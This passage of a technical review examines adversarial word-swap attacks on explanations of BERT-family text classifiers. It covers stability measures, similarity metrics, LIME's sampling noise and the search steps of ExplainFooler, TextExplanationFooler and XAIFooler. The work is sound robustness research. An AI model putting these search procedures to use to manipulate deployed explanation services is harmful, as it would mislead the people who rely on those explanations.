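The cosine similarity of the sentence vectors is 0.98. The paper's formula for the text distance also adds 1 to the similarity and halves the result, so $d_s = 1 - (0.98 + 1)/2 = 0.01$ and $k = 52.5$, but the paper's figure shows $k = 30$. The simpler distance $d_s = 1 - 0.98 = 0.02$ gives a $k$ of about 26. Rounding can explain the remaining difference, since a similarity of 0.9825 would give exactly 30. The other five examples in the figure also fit the simpler distance and not the halved one, so the printed values seem to be half of what the written formula would produce.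 This doesn't affect the ranking of models within the paper, because halving the denominator doubles every $k$, but values computed from the formula aren't directly comparable with the printed examples.

In the same example, $k$ is sensitive to small errors in the text distance. A similarity that rounds to 0.98 may be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, and $k$ then ranges from 21 to 35. This sensitivity increases as the two texts get closer, so a few nearly identical pairs can dominate the average over a dataset.

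Both definitions also involve a maximum that nobody can compute, because there are too many possible rewordings to check. Researchers instead run an attack and report the worst text it finds. A better attack might find a worse one, so the reported $r$ is an upper limit on the true value and the reported $k$ is a lower limit. When Ivankay and colleagues replaced their first attack with a newer one, the estimated $k$ based on sentence vectors rose by about 30% to 50% for most models, although the models and explanation methods had not changed. Even the newer attack does not search directly for the maximum in the definition of $k$, because it keeps the word swap that changes the explanation most rather than the one with the highest ratio.

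### A joint criterion for predictions and explanations

Both $r$ and $k$ leave out any reworded text that gets a different label. This makes sense for studying explanation discrepancies, but it can make a poor classifier look good. Suppose a review has 100 acceptable rewordings. Sixty flip the label, and the other forty keep exactly the same label and explanation. Then $r = 1$ and $k = 0$, the best possible values, even though the classifier gets most of the rewordings wrong.

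The standard of Chen and Ji, the same predictions for the same reasons, rules this classifier out. One can write it as a condition on every nearby text:

$$\text{for all } \tilde s \in N(s): \quad \hat y(\tilde s) = \hat y(s) \quad \text{and} \quad d\big[A(\tilde s), A(s)\big] \le \theta,$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted label and $\theta$ is a tolerance for the explanation. The classifier with sixty flipped labels fails the first half. Model B, which switches from "clever" to "cinema", passes the first half and fails the second. The share of test texts that meet both conditions is then a single score for the classifier and explanation method together.

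The criterion still has gaps. A classifier that labels every text "positive" never changes its prediction, and its explanation may never change either, so one also has to check that the labels are correct. As with $r$ and $k$, an attack can show that a text fails but not that it passes, because a better search might still find a failure. Finally, one has to choose the tolerance $\theta$, and setting it to zero would fail almost any method with a random component.

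### Comparing two lists of word scores

The distance $d$ need not come from the Pearson correlation, and researchers use at least half a dozen alternatives. A small invented example shows how far they can disagree. A classifier labels a review positive, and someone then replaces "clever" with "smart". The label stays the same, but five words get these scores:

| Word | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
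| clever / smart | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| warm | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| cinema | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| long | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Most of the credit has moved from the first word to "cinema". For original scores $a_i$ and new scores $b_i$, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the Pearson correlation is

$$\mathrm{PCC} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

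In this example, the correlation is about −0.02, which means there is practically no linear relationship. Large scores influence the result most, which is usually desirable. But the correlation is unaffected by changes in overall scale. If every score were halved, the correlation between the original and new scores would be 1. The L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared differences, reflects such a change. It is 0.71 in this example, but whether that is large depends on the typical size of the scores.

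Rank correlations use only the order of the words. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the two standard formulas. Spearman's correlation compares each word's old rank $R_i$ with its new rank $\tilde R_i$ among $n$ words:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i (R_i - \tilde R_i)^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

"Clever", now "smart", falls from first to third, "film" falls from third to fourth, and "cinema" rises from fourth to first. The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho = 1 - 84/120 = 0.3$. Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of words. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs reverse it,

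$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Of the ten pairs, six keep their order and four reverse it, which gives $\tau = 0.2$.

These values come from ranking the words from the most positive score to the most negative. *Uncertainty Gating* instead ranks features by the absolute size of their scores, so that strong evidence against a label also counts as important. Ranking the words that way here, with tied words sharing the average of their ranks, lowers Spearman's correlation from 0.3 to about −0.24. A paper that reports a rank correlation without saying how it ranked the words therefore omits a choice that can change the correlation's sign.

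Another common choice is to set negative correlations to zero. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* does this with Spearman's correlation, on the grounds that negative values would needlessly lower the average. But this clipping makes explanations look more stable. If one text has a correlation of 0.4 and another has −0.4, clipping raises their average from 0 to 0.2. Even unrelated rankings will have an average above zero after clipping.

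Readers may look only at the highest-scoring words in an explanation. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring words that both explanations have in common, where $k$ is a number of words and not the constant above. The top two words are "clever" and "warm" before the change and "cinema" and "warm" after it, so the top-2 overlap is 0.5. Some papers use a percentage of the words instead of a fixed number. Ivankay and colleagues report the overlap for the top 10%, 30% and 50% in their first paper, and *Perturbing Inputs* uses the top 50%. The overlap expected by chance depends on this percentage. Two random rankings share, on average, half of their top 50%, so an overlap of 0.5 there is no better than chance.

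The Jaccard index divides the number of words that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Over all the words in the example, the two lists share four of the six distinct words, so $J = 0.67$. If "clever" and "smart" count as the same word, $J = 1.0$, even though most of the credit has moved to "cinema", because the index does not depend on scores or order. It is more useful for the top few words. For the top two, $J = 1/3$.

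### Position in the sentence and depth in the list

*Perturbing Inputs* also introduced a measure that depends on where the important words are in the sentence. The location of mass is the average position of the words, weighted by their scores:

$$\mathrm{LOM} = \frac{\sum_t t \, a_t}{\sum_t a_t},$$

where $t$ is the position, starting from 0. If the five words stand in the order of the table, the location of mass moves from 0.42 to 1.94, or about one and a half words to the right. This is a crude summary, since many different explanations have the same centre. If all the credit moved from the middle word to the first and last words equally, the location of mass would not change at all. Positive and negative scores can also nearly cancel in the denominator, which makes the result erratic.

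Rank-biased overlap (RBO) instead gives extra weight to the top of the list. It calculates the overlap of the top one word, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives each successive overlap less weight. With $A_{:i}$ for the first $i$ words of list $A$, the version for lists of $n$ words is

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{n} p^{\,i-1}\, \frac{|A_{:i} \cap B_{:i}|}{i} \; + \; p^{\,n}\, \frac{|A_{:n} \cap B_{:n}|}{n}.$$

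The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a small value puts most of the weight on the first few words. The last term covers the weight left over at the end of the list. Some papers omit this term, which would give two identical lists of five words a score of only 0.41 at $p = 0.9$. In the example, the overlaps at the five depths are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.75 and 0.8, so RBO is 0.26 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.65 at $p = 0.9$.

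The table below collects the results. The correlations compare the words place by place, so "smart" automatically takes the place of "clever".

| Measure | "Smart" as a new word | "Smart" matched with "clever" |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | – | −0.02 |
| Spearman | – | 0.30 |
| Kendall | – | 0.20 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard, all words | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.65 | 0.83 |

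The same two explanations are unrelated by one measure and identical by another. Even the scores from the two versions of rank-biased overlap (RBO) differ by a factor of about 2.5.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023) argue in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* that a good measure for text should give more weight to the top of the list, use the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and handle lists with different words or lengths. They chose RBO, which they judged the only candidate to meet every condition. But RBO weights each word by its rank, not its score. If the top two words swap places, RBO falls by the same amount whether the gap between their scores was 0.01 or 0.8. Explanations often contain words with nearly equal scores, so RBO can change a lot when the scores have hardly changed. Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the scores but lacks RBO's strengths, so reporting both is more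 informative than reporting either alone.

The words of the two texts must also be matched before any of these comparisons. Language models split rare words into pieces, and a synonym may have more pieces than the original word. *Perturbing Inputs* gives each word the score of the piece with the largest absolute value, keeping its sign. This choice affects every measure in the table. Averaging the scores instead would make them partly cancel when their signs differ.

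### How much an explanation varies when the text does not

Because LIME relies on random sampling, its explanation can vary even when the text does not. A study that ignores this variation will attribute some of it to the rewording. Burger, Chen and Le measured it by explaining the predictions of BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on unchanged texts. They varied only the number of shortened copies that LIME makes of each text, from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from the default of 5,000 copies.

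| Texts | Average length (tokens) | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, classified for gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of medical symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

Changing only the number of copies reduced the similarity by 16 to 28.5 percentage points on average. The effect was largest for long reviews, because LIME estimates a score for each word and so needs more copies when there are more words. The effect shrank as the number of copies grew. On IMDB, slight changes to the number mattered a lot below about 4,000 copies.

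*Perturbing Inputs* ran LIME with only 500 copies, which according to Burger and colleagues leads to a significant overestimate of LIME's instability. This criticism doesn't apply to the paper's results for integrated gradients, a method that involves no random sampling. But integrated gradients has settings, such as the baseline input and the number of points on the path, that one can vary on an unchanged text in the same way.

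The baseline can account for a large part of an attack's apparent effect. In the later experiments of *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, rerunning LIME on unchanged IMDB reviews with DistilBERT kept 83% of the top five words, compared with 75% after the attack. Of the 25 percentage points lost after the attack, 17 were therefore also lost without one. The difference was clearer in the order of the top words, where one minus the clipped Spearman correlation was 0.34 for unchanged reviews and 0.65 after the attack. Another attack, which aimed to change the location of mass, moved the centre of the explanation but kept 89% of the top five words, more than the reruns on unchanged reviews did.

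Subtracting the baseline isn't quite enough, because an attack tries many rewordings and keeps the one whose explanation looks most different. If each explanation contains random error, the search will favour rewordings whose explanations look different by chance. On the symptom descriptions, repeated explanations of the same text were 84.0% similar on average, but similarity fell as low as 72.9%. A search over many word swaps could end up near the lower figure even if none of them had any effect. A simple remedy is to explain the chosen rewording again with a fresh random sample and report only the second result. Another is to use the same random sample for the original and reworded texts, where the method allows it.

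Recent work on Shapley values has found that the choice of measure can hide instability that exists even when the input hasn't changed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeatedly explained the same predictions from tabular data, such as loan applications. In one case, two runs on the same refused application had no top-three features in common. To judge whether differences were large, they compared each pair of runs with a reference value from randomly generated scores or rankings. The share of pairs above the reference rounded to 0% on all four datasets by L2 distance, but was between 24% and 49% for a transformer model by top-3 Jaccard distance. When several features have nearly the same score, tiny changes in the scores can change which ones rank highest.

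Their results are also a reason not to choose an explanation method for its stability alone. Summarising the reference data into a few clusters made repeated runs agree much better. But on one credit dataset, 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations differed by more than the top-3 threshold from a reference explanation based on all the training data.

### The same attack with nine different measures

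An attack on an explanation doesn't flip the predicted label, so its success has to be defined by a threshold, such as the similarity between the original and new explanations falling below 50%. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, tested how the choice of similarity measure affects the result. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, reported the same comparison and extended it to synonyms.

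The experiments attacked LIME explanations of DistilBERT's predictions on the gender-bias tweets and the symptom descriptions. Each attack used one of nine similarity measures to choose its word swaps and stopped when the similarity between the original and new explanations fell below 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. There were 50 attacks for each combination of measure and threshold, or 1,800 per dataset. The experiments excluded IMDB because it would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

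With the measure labelled Kendall's tau, between 95% and 100% of attacks succeeded at every threshold on both datasets. With a Jaccard index that weights words by their original scores, at most 14% succeeded, and none did on the tweets at thresholds of 50% or below. The model and explanation method were the same in both cases, but the measure guided the search, so the attacks also produced different texts. At the 60% threshold on the symptom descriptions, successful attacks changed about 4% of the words with the Kendall measure and 20% with weighted Jaccard, so a stricter measure pushes the attack towards texts that no longer mean the same thing.

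The success rate with "Kendall" is nearly perfect because the published formula counts the positions at which the two lists contain different words, whereas Kendall's correlation is based on how many pairs of words have reversed order. If the last of ten words moves to the top of a list and the others keep their order, all ten positions hold a different word, so the formula gives a similarity of 0. The real Kendall correlation is 0.6, because only 9 of the 45 pairs have reversed. LIME gives many words scores close to zero, so random variation is enough to reorder them. The paper rightly concludes that its measure is too sensitive for this purpose, but the result is not evidence for or against using the standard Kendall correlation.

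The other measures are also hard to compare at a single threshold, because a similarity of 50% means something different for each. Two lists of equal length have a Jaccard index of 0.5 when a third of the words in each are missing from the other. In one symptom description, the attack changed "a lot of heartburn" to "a lots of heartburn" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" remained by far the most important word, scoring about three times as high as the next word before the attack and six times as high afterwards. A doctor would probably regard the explanations as nearly the same. The similarity was 0.75 by RBO at $p = 0.5$, 0.90 by weighted Jaccard and 0.10 by the position count. At a threshold of 60%, the attack would fail by the first two measures and clearly succeed by the third.

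The threshold must also be well below LIME's own variation. The 2024 paper uses thresholds only up to 60% because those near 70% approach the differences that LIME can show on unchanged text for some datasets and settings. Results at 30% or 40% are therefore better evidence of a real effect than results at 60%, but the searches had to change more words to reach them.

### What to do with synonyms

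If an attack replaces "worried" with "alarmed", "worried" can no longer appear in the explanation. Most measures for ranked lists count it as missing, which exaggerates the change. One solution, which Burger and colleagues used in 2023, is to forbid the attack from changing the most important words. The other is to give partial credit for synonyms, which the second half of the 2025 paper covers.

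The attack records which word replaced which, so each original word $a$ has a known counterpart $M(a)$. A function $\mathrm{Syn}$ gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1, based on word embeddings. The synonym-weighted Jaccard index is

$$J_W(A, B) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} \mathrm{Syn}\big(a, M(a)\big)}{|A \cup B|}.$$

An unchanged word counts as 1, and a word that disappears from the explanation counts as 0. If "clever" and "smart" have a similarity of 0.8, the index for the five-word example rises from 4/6, or 0.67, to 4.8/6, or 0.80. But the two words still count separately in the denominator, so even a perfect synonym would give only 5/6, or 0.83. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) presents a corrected version that counts each matched pair once, which gives 4.8/5, or 0.96.

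The adapted position count multiplies each mismatch by $1 - \mathrm{Syn}$, so a close synonym in the same position adds almost nothing to the count. Spearman's footrule, which is a different measure from Spearman's correlation, adds up how many places each word has moved. The adapted version divides this distance by $\mathrm{Syn}$ if a word has been replaced, so a poor synonym adds more to the total. However, if the new word has the same rank as the old one, the distance is 0 divided by $\mathrm{Syn}$, which is 0 even if the two words have little in common.

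The next table gives the share of attacks on the symptom descriptions that succeeded at the 50% threshold. The third column covers new attacks guided by the weighted measure. For the last column, the authors recalculated the similarity for the attacks in the second column.

| Measure | Standard | Weighted by score | Weighted by synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position count ("Kendall") | 100% | 72% | 96% |
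| Jaccard | 98% | 2% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 60% | 0% |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 24% | – | 24% |
| RBO, $p = 0.7$ | 20% | – | 12% |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 8% | – | 0% |

Nearly all the successes under Jaccard and the footrule disappear when synonyms are taken into account. The authors conclude that earlier findings of instability under these measures are suspect. That is fair for studies that relied on them alone, but the table makes the correction look larger than it is. Each attack stopped soon after it crossed the threshold, so a small upward correction to the similarity score was enough to turn success into failure. For Jaccard, the average similarity of the successful attacks rose only from 0.47 to 0.57, while the success rate fell from 98% to 8%.

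In addition, the attacks in the last column were designed to lower the standard measure. The authors applied the synonym weights only afterwards, because repeating the search would have taken more than a month. An attack that targeted the weighted measure from the start would probably do better.

Burger repeated the analysis with a second set of embeddings and with WordNet, which records only whether two words are synonyms. The second embeddings gave almost the same results as the first. With WordNet, the average success rate for Jaccard on the symptom descriptions was 28%, compared with 64% for the standard measure and 8% for the original embeddings. WordNet identifies fewer synonyms than the embeddings, so the footrule similarities should have been lower, but their average was higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.62. This suggests that the formula matters at least as much as the synonyms.

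Burger's paper opens with a pair of explanations that illustrates both problems. The original list is "rash", "body", "worried", "really", "sick", "feeling", "over". The new one is "body", "rash", "alarmed", "feeling", "sickly", "over", "real". No position holds the same word in both lists, so "Kendall" gives 0, or 0.23 with synonym weights. The real Kendall correlation counts reversed pairs. If each replacement is matched with its original, 16 of the 21 pairs keep their order and the correlation is 0.52. In this example, using the correct formula changes the result more than adding synonym weights to the wrong one.

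A robustness measure should also reflect changes in score between matched synonyms, because the test is meant to find out whether the model treats "smart" as it treated "clever". In the five-word example, a Jaccard index of 1.0 correctly shows that every word has a counterpart, but it does not reflect that "smart" has only a sixth of the score that "clever" had. It therefore makes sense to use synonyms to decide which words to compare, and then to compare their scores with a correlation or another measure that takes the size of the scores into account.

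### What a sound measurement reports

A result such as "the attack reduced the correlation to 0.3" is hard to interpret by itself. A reader needs at least the following information:

- How many rewordings flipped the label, since $r$ and $k$ leave these out, and how accurate the classifier was to begin with.
- How much the explanation varies on unchanged text, with the same settings and the same measure. For methods with a random component, the final comparison should use a fresh sample.
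- How much random synonym swaps change the explanation. Ivankay and colleagues and Burger and colleagues both include such a test, which separates the effect of any rewording from the effect of a deliberate search.
- How far the meaning of the text moved, with the exact formula for the distance, and preferably with human judgements, because sentence encoders and perplexity are themselves only models.
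- At least one measure based on scores and one based on the top words, together with the rules for ranking, clipping and matching synonyms. For lists with different words, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) describes a form of Kendall's measure with a built-in penalty for items that appear in only one top-$k$ list.
- How many candidates the attack tried, because a longer search can only find the same or a worse case.
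- The spread of results across texts and repeated runs as well as the average. Hwang and colleagues recommend this for SHAP, and Burger and colleagues found in 2023 that some documents were much easier to manipulate than others.

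## How are such inputs found, and how far do the explanations move?

Researchers have built four main attacks that search for rewordings with the same label and a different explanation. ExplainFooler, which Sinha and colleagues introduced in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, dates from 2021. Ivankay and colleagues followed in 2022 with TextExplanationFooler and then TransformerExplanationAttack, and Burger and colleagues added XAIFooler in 2023. All four run the same basic search, which resembles the one TextFooler uses to flip labels:

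1. Rank the words of the text by how much each one matters.
2. Propose substitutes for the top-ranked word.
3. Discard any substitute that changes the predicted label.
4. Explain the prediction again for each remaining substitute, and keep the one that moves the explanation furthest from the original.
5. Go on to the next word, until the attack has changed as many words as it may.

This search is greedy, meaning it settles one word before trying the next and never goes back. If an attack may change four words of a 45-word news item and has 15 substitutes for each word, there are about 7.5 billion ways to do this. TextExplanationFooler needs 45 explanations to rank the words and, if every word it tries yields a useful swap, 60 more to choose the substitutes. However, a greedy search can miss two swaps that have a large effect only in combination.

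The attacks differ mainly in how they rank words and where their substitutes come from:

| Attack | Words it tries first | Substitutes | Explanation methods attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainFooler | Those whose removal most changes the prediction | Up to 50 neighbours in a synonym embedding | Integrated gradients, LIME |
| TextExplanationFooler | Those whose masking most changes the explanation | 15 neighbours in a synonym embedding | Gradient saliency, integrated gradients, attention |
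| TransformerExplanationAttack | Those whose masking most changes the explanation | 15 suggestions from a language model | Gradient saliency, integrated gradients, attention |
| XAIFooler | Those whose removal most changes the prediction, except the top words of the explanation | Neighbours in a synonym embedding | LIME |

None of these attacks needs access to the model's weights. TextExplanationFooler uses only the model's outputs and explanations, although Burger and colleagues say it assumes access to the model's internals and call it unrealistic for that reason. Some explanation methods need gradients, but whoever runs the classifier can compute those. A service that returns an explanation with every prediction therefore gives an attacker everything the search requires.

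### How much of the movement needs no attacker

Sinha and colleagues ran ExplainFooler on 500 sentences from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. With fewer than 10% of the words changed, which means a single swap in a sentence of 11 to 20 words, the average rank correlation between DistilBERT's old and new integrated gradients was 0.65. When they chose among the possible rewordings at random, it was 0.80. An unchanged sentence would score 1, because integrated gradients involves no random sampling. Random swaps therefore produced 20 of the 35 points by which the correlation fell. On longer texts they produced even more of the fall:

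| Texts | Random swaps | ExplainFooler | Share of the fall that random swaps produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 sentences | 0.80 | 0.65 | 57% |
| AG News items | 0.86 | 0.81 | 74% |
| IMDB reviews | 0.71 | 0.69 | 94% |

The search can even do worse than chance. The figures in the table come from a version that maximises the L2 distance between explanations. Another version, which tries to shift the location of mass, reached only 0.78 on SST-2. With LIME on AG News, when 30% to 40% of the words had changed, RoBERTa's correlation was 0.51 after the L2 attack and 0.36 after random swaps. A large L2 distance doesn't guarantee a large change in ranking, and LIME's sampling adds noise of its own. (The paper also lists the overlap of top words for LIME on SST-2, but those figures match its rank correlations in every entry, so they are presumably a copying error.)

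RoBERTa is the clearest case of explanations changing while the output stays the same. Its average confidence in the correct label was 0.98 both before any swaps and after four. Yet on SST-2, the correlation between its original and new explanations fell to 0.64 with under 10% of the words changed. DistilBERT's correlation fell about as far, but its confidence also dropped from 0.97 to 0.82 over four swaps, so some of the later change in its explanations accompanied a change in its output. For a BERT model with adversarial training, the correlation fell further, to 0.53.

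One of the paper's examples is the phrase "a sometimes tedious film". Replacing "tedious" with "exasperating" moved the centre of DistilBERT's explanation by 0.82 of a word and lowered the model's confidence only from 0.98 to 0.97. Two more swaps, which produced "a occasionally exasperating flick", raised the total shift only to 0.95 but cut the confidence to 0.57.

In Burger and colleagues' experiments, XAIFooler did not change the top words of each original explanation (five for an IMDB review, three for a description of medical symptoms and two for a tweet). It also required these words to remain somewhere in the new explanation. The table gives the average share of these words that stayed at the top of LIME's explanations of RoBERTa's predictions.

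| Texts | LIME rerun, text unchanged | Random swaps | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews (top five) | 82% | 78% | 72% |
| Symptom descriptions (top three) | 76% | 77% | 67% |
| Tweets (top two) | 93% | 79% | 78% |

On IMDB, rerunning LIME on unchanged text displaced an average of 0.9 of the top five words, random swaps displaced 1.1, and XAIFooler displaced 1.4. The deliberate search therefore displaced only half a word more than LIME's own variation. On the symptom descriptions, the search had a visible effect and random swaps did not. On the tweets, random swaps accounted for nearly all of the displacement. XAIFooler is allowed to change at least three words in any text, which is over a quarter of an 11-word tweet. It is also unclear from the description of the random test whether it spared the top words. If it didn't, it would have removed some of them simply by replacing them,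 most often in short texts.

As with DistilBERT, the order of the top words is better evidence that the search matters. For the top five words on IMDB, the clipped rank correlation with the original order was 0.48 for unchanged reviews, which reflects LIME's usual variation. It was also 0.48 after random swaps, but fell to 0.24 after XAIFooler's attack.

Replacing steps of each attack's search with random choices shows how much each step contributes. Ivankay and colleagues found that TextExplanationFooler lost little when it tried words in random order, but lost most of its advantage when it picked substitutes at random. The order mattered less as the attack changed more words, because it eventually reached most of the useful ones anyway. In XAIFooler, both steps mattered. A score for how far the top words moved in the ranking was 3.51 with both steps random, 4.63 with only the order random,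 and 6.11 with the full search. XAIFooler stops after few changes, so a poor order wastes a larger share of them.

### Swaps that work on other models

TextExplanationFooler had the broadest test of the four. Ivankay and colleagues attacked six kinds of classifier, from a small convolutional network to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on five datasets of news items and reviews. The attack changed explanations more than random swaps did on every dataset, with every model and every explanation method. For gradient saliency and integrated gradients, no kind of model was clearly more stable than the others. Attention weights were more stable in transformers than in an LSTM with an attention layer.

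That finding about transformers leaves out differences within the model. BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each head produces its own weights. Ivankay and colleagues attacked each of the 144 heads separately, because averaging them would cancel out much of the movement. With up to 20% of the words changed, heads in later layers moved more than heads in earlier ones, while heads in the same layer moved by similar amounts. They don't explain why, but vectors in later layers may already mix information from many words, so that a single swap affects more of them. Whatever the cause, anyone who uses attention as an explanation should check which layer it comes from.

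An attacker who can't query the target model can prepare word swaps on another model. Ivankay and colleagues computed swaps for one combination of model and explanation method and tried them on others. These swaps lowered the correlation more than random swaps did, in some cases by about 0.4 more when a tenth of the words had changed, but much less than an attack on the target itself. So some of the change in explanations comes from what different models have learned in common, and some is specific to one model and one explanation method.

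A cruder version needs no computation at the time of the attack. Ivankay and colleagues ran TextExplanationFooler on half of each test set, with all their models and explanation methods, and recorded the most frequent replacement for each word. They then applied the resulting list to the other half, starting with the most frequent swaps. This also beat random swaps. Some of the swaps are strange, however. For film reviews, the most common one replaces "movie" with "cinematographic", and others replace "film" with "cine" and "great" with "whopping". For news, the most common one replaces "reuters", a news agency, with "goldman", a bank.

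### Better searches find larger changes

TransformerExplanationAttack finds larger changes in explanations than its predecessor because it chooses substitutes based on context. Ivankay and colleagues blank out a word and use DistilBERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, to suggest replacements, whereas a synonym embedding gives the same neighbours for a word in every sentence. The attack blanks out up to 15% of the words at once and fills the gaps together, which makes it about as fast as its predecessor.

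The new attack's estimates of $k$ were 30% to 50% higher when a sentence encoder measured the change in the text, and 50% to 150% higher for most combinations of model and explanation method when perplexity measured it. The explanations moved further on average, and the texts were more fluent. Fluency reduces the perplexity distance, which is the denominator of $k$, so the largest increases are probably due more to fluency than to larger changes in the explanations.

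Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, replaced the greedy search with a genetic algorithm that keeps ten reworded versions of a text at a time. In each generation, it drops the worse half, joins the beginning of one remaining version to the end of another, and swaps more words in the results. It runs for up to ten generations. Unlike a greedy search, it can combine several partial solutions.

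With rank-biased overlap as the measure ($p = 0.5$), the genetic search brought the similarity of LIME's explanations below 30% for 45% of the symptom descriptions, while the greedy search did so for 9%. Successful attacks changed about 11% of the words with either method, so the genetic search did not, on average, need fewer swaps. With the Jaccard index and a threshold of 40%, however, the greedy search had the higher success rate, 65% to 50%.

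These results come from 20 texts per dataset, because the genetic search took about 250% longer. Rates such as 9% and 22% are impossible with 20 texts but fit 23, so the two searches may not have covered exactly the same texts. A wider search also has more chances to succeed through LIME's random error alone, and the comparison didn't rerun LIME on unchanged text to show how often this happened. Still, the wide gap between 9% and 45% suggests that greedy attacks miss many rewordings that would work.

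Work on images has moved towards attacks that need less access and fewer steps. *eXIAA* (2025) describes a one-step attack that takes an image from the runner-up class and uses its explanation to disrupt the explanation of the original image. Its developers suggest that the approach could extend to text. That would require turning the change into real words, a difficulty that led earlier researchers to use word swaps.

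### When the swap changes the meaning

Some of the most striking results come from edits that change the text's meaning. In one sports item, TransformerExplanationAttack changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", and the correlation between the explanations fell to 0.02. The original headline is about the quarterback Ben Roethlisberger facing another team's winning streak, but the Steelers are his own team. "Steelers" is also strong evidence that the item is about sport, so a faithful explanation should give the word credit. The change in the explanation may therefore be entirely correct.

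TextExplanationFooler changed "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key". "Press" can mean newspapers, but not here, and an embedding with one vector per word cannot separate the two senses. The language model makes a different kind of mistake because it predicts a replacement from the surrounding words alone, and many words with unrelated meanings may fit the same context.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how common such mistakes are in the lists that attacks choose from. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News, collected 30 candidates for each and sorted them with the help of WordNet. The table gives the average number of candidates of each type.

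| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Other forms of the same word | Antonyms | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT filling a gap | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |

A typical list thus contains no true synonym, and the language model offers fewer synonyms than the embedding. TransformerExplanationAttack may therefore have gained fluency but preserved meaning less well. WordNet is a strict test, since a word can fit without appearing in its lists, but it is unlikely to have missed 27 good candidates out of 30. Drawing candidates from WordNet itself doesn't solve the problem either. Of 26,600 swaps that the PWWS attack made in AG News, only 20% used a synonym in the right sense, while 75% used one from another sense. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend",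 but "I highly recommend it" in a film review can't become "I highly urge it".

Human judges are just as critical. When Hauser and colleagues showed them swaps with a few words of context, the judges on average at least somewhat agreed that the meaning survived for only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 3% of those from BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest replacements. If swaps were independent, a text with three TextFooler swaps would have about a 1.4% chance ($0.24^3$) of keeping its meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that 38% of the rewordings from two prediction attacks introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the attacks' limits until people judged the meaning and grammar acceptable, the success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points.

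The four explanation attacks relied on automatic checks, which compare sentence vectors, perplexity and grammar. Similarity scores were usually high. For TextExplanationFooler they stayed above 0.7 in most cases, and for XAIFooler on IMDB they averaged about 0.9. But "newspaper the delete key" scores 0.8, and the altered headline about the Steelers scores 0.97. BAE accepts only rewordings with a similarity of at least 0.936, yet the judges rejected nearly all its swaps. Hauser and colleagues found, however, that swaps with higher scores were more likely to satisfy people. Similarity is therefore useful for comparing large groups of texts, but it can't establish that any single rewording is acceptable.

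Perplexity and grammar checks measure whether the text reads like normal English, and by this standard the attacks do some damage. ExplainFooler's texts for DistilBERT had an average perplexity of 287 on SST-2, compared with 131 for the originals, and on AG News it rose from 76 to 241. XAIFooler raised perplexity on IMDB from 34 to 63 with RoBERTa, though random swaps raised it to 74. On SST-2, the number of grammatical errors in ExplainFooler's texts differed from the originals' by about 0.6 per sentence. Such counts may be too low, because Chiang and Lee found that the usual grammar checker misses most wrong verb forms. A swap can also pass every check and still be wrong. In one symptom description, Burger and Walter's greedy search changed the location of a patient's rash from the knees to the "hips".

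Demanding a larger change in the explanation tends to make the text worse. Burger and colleagues tested four similarity thresholds on one patient's description of headaches. To bring the similarity between the original and new explanations below 60%, the attack only had to change "pain relievers" to "agony relievers". To get below 30%, it made seven word swaps, which produced phrases like "strived taking" and "don't appears to aiding much". Throughout, "headaches" remained the top word, with about ten times the score of the next, and only the minor words changed order.

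The figures from prediction attacks don't transfer directly to explanation attacks. To flip a correct label, a prediction attack has to find words that push the model towards another category, and these words will often change the meaning. An explanation attack discards every candidate that flips the label, and it can succeed with a single swap. Both differences should make its texts more faithful to the originals. However, a search for the largest change in the explanation may favour the words that change the meaning most. Human ratings of the swaps would show which effect is stronger, but the four papers rely on automatic scores instead.

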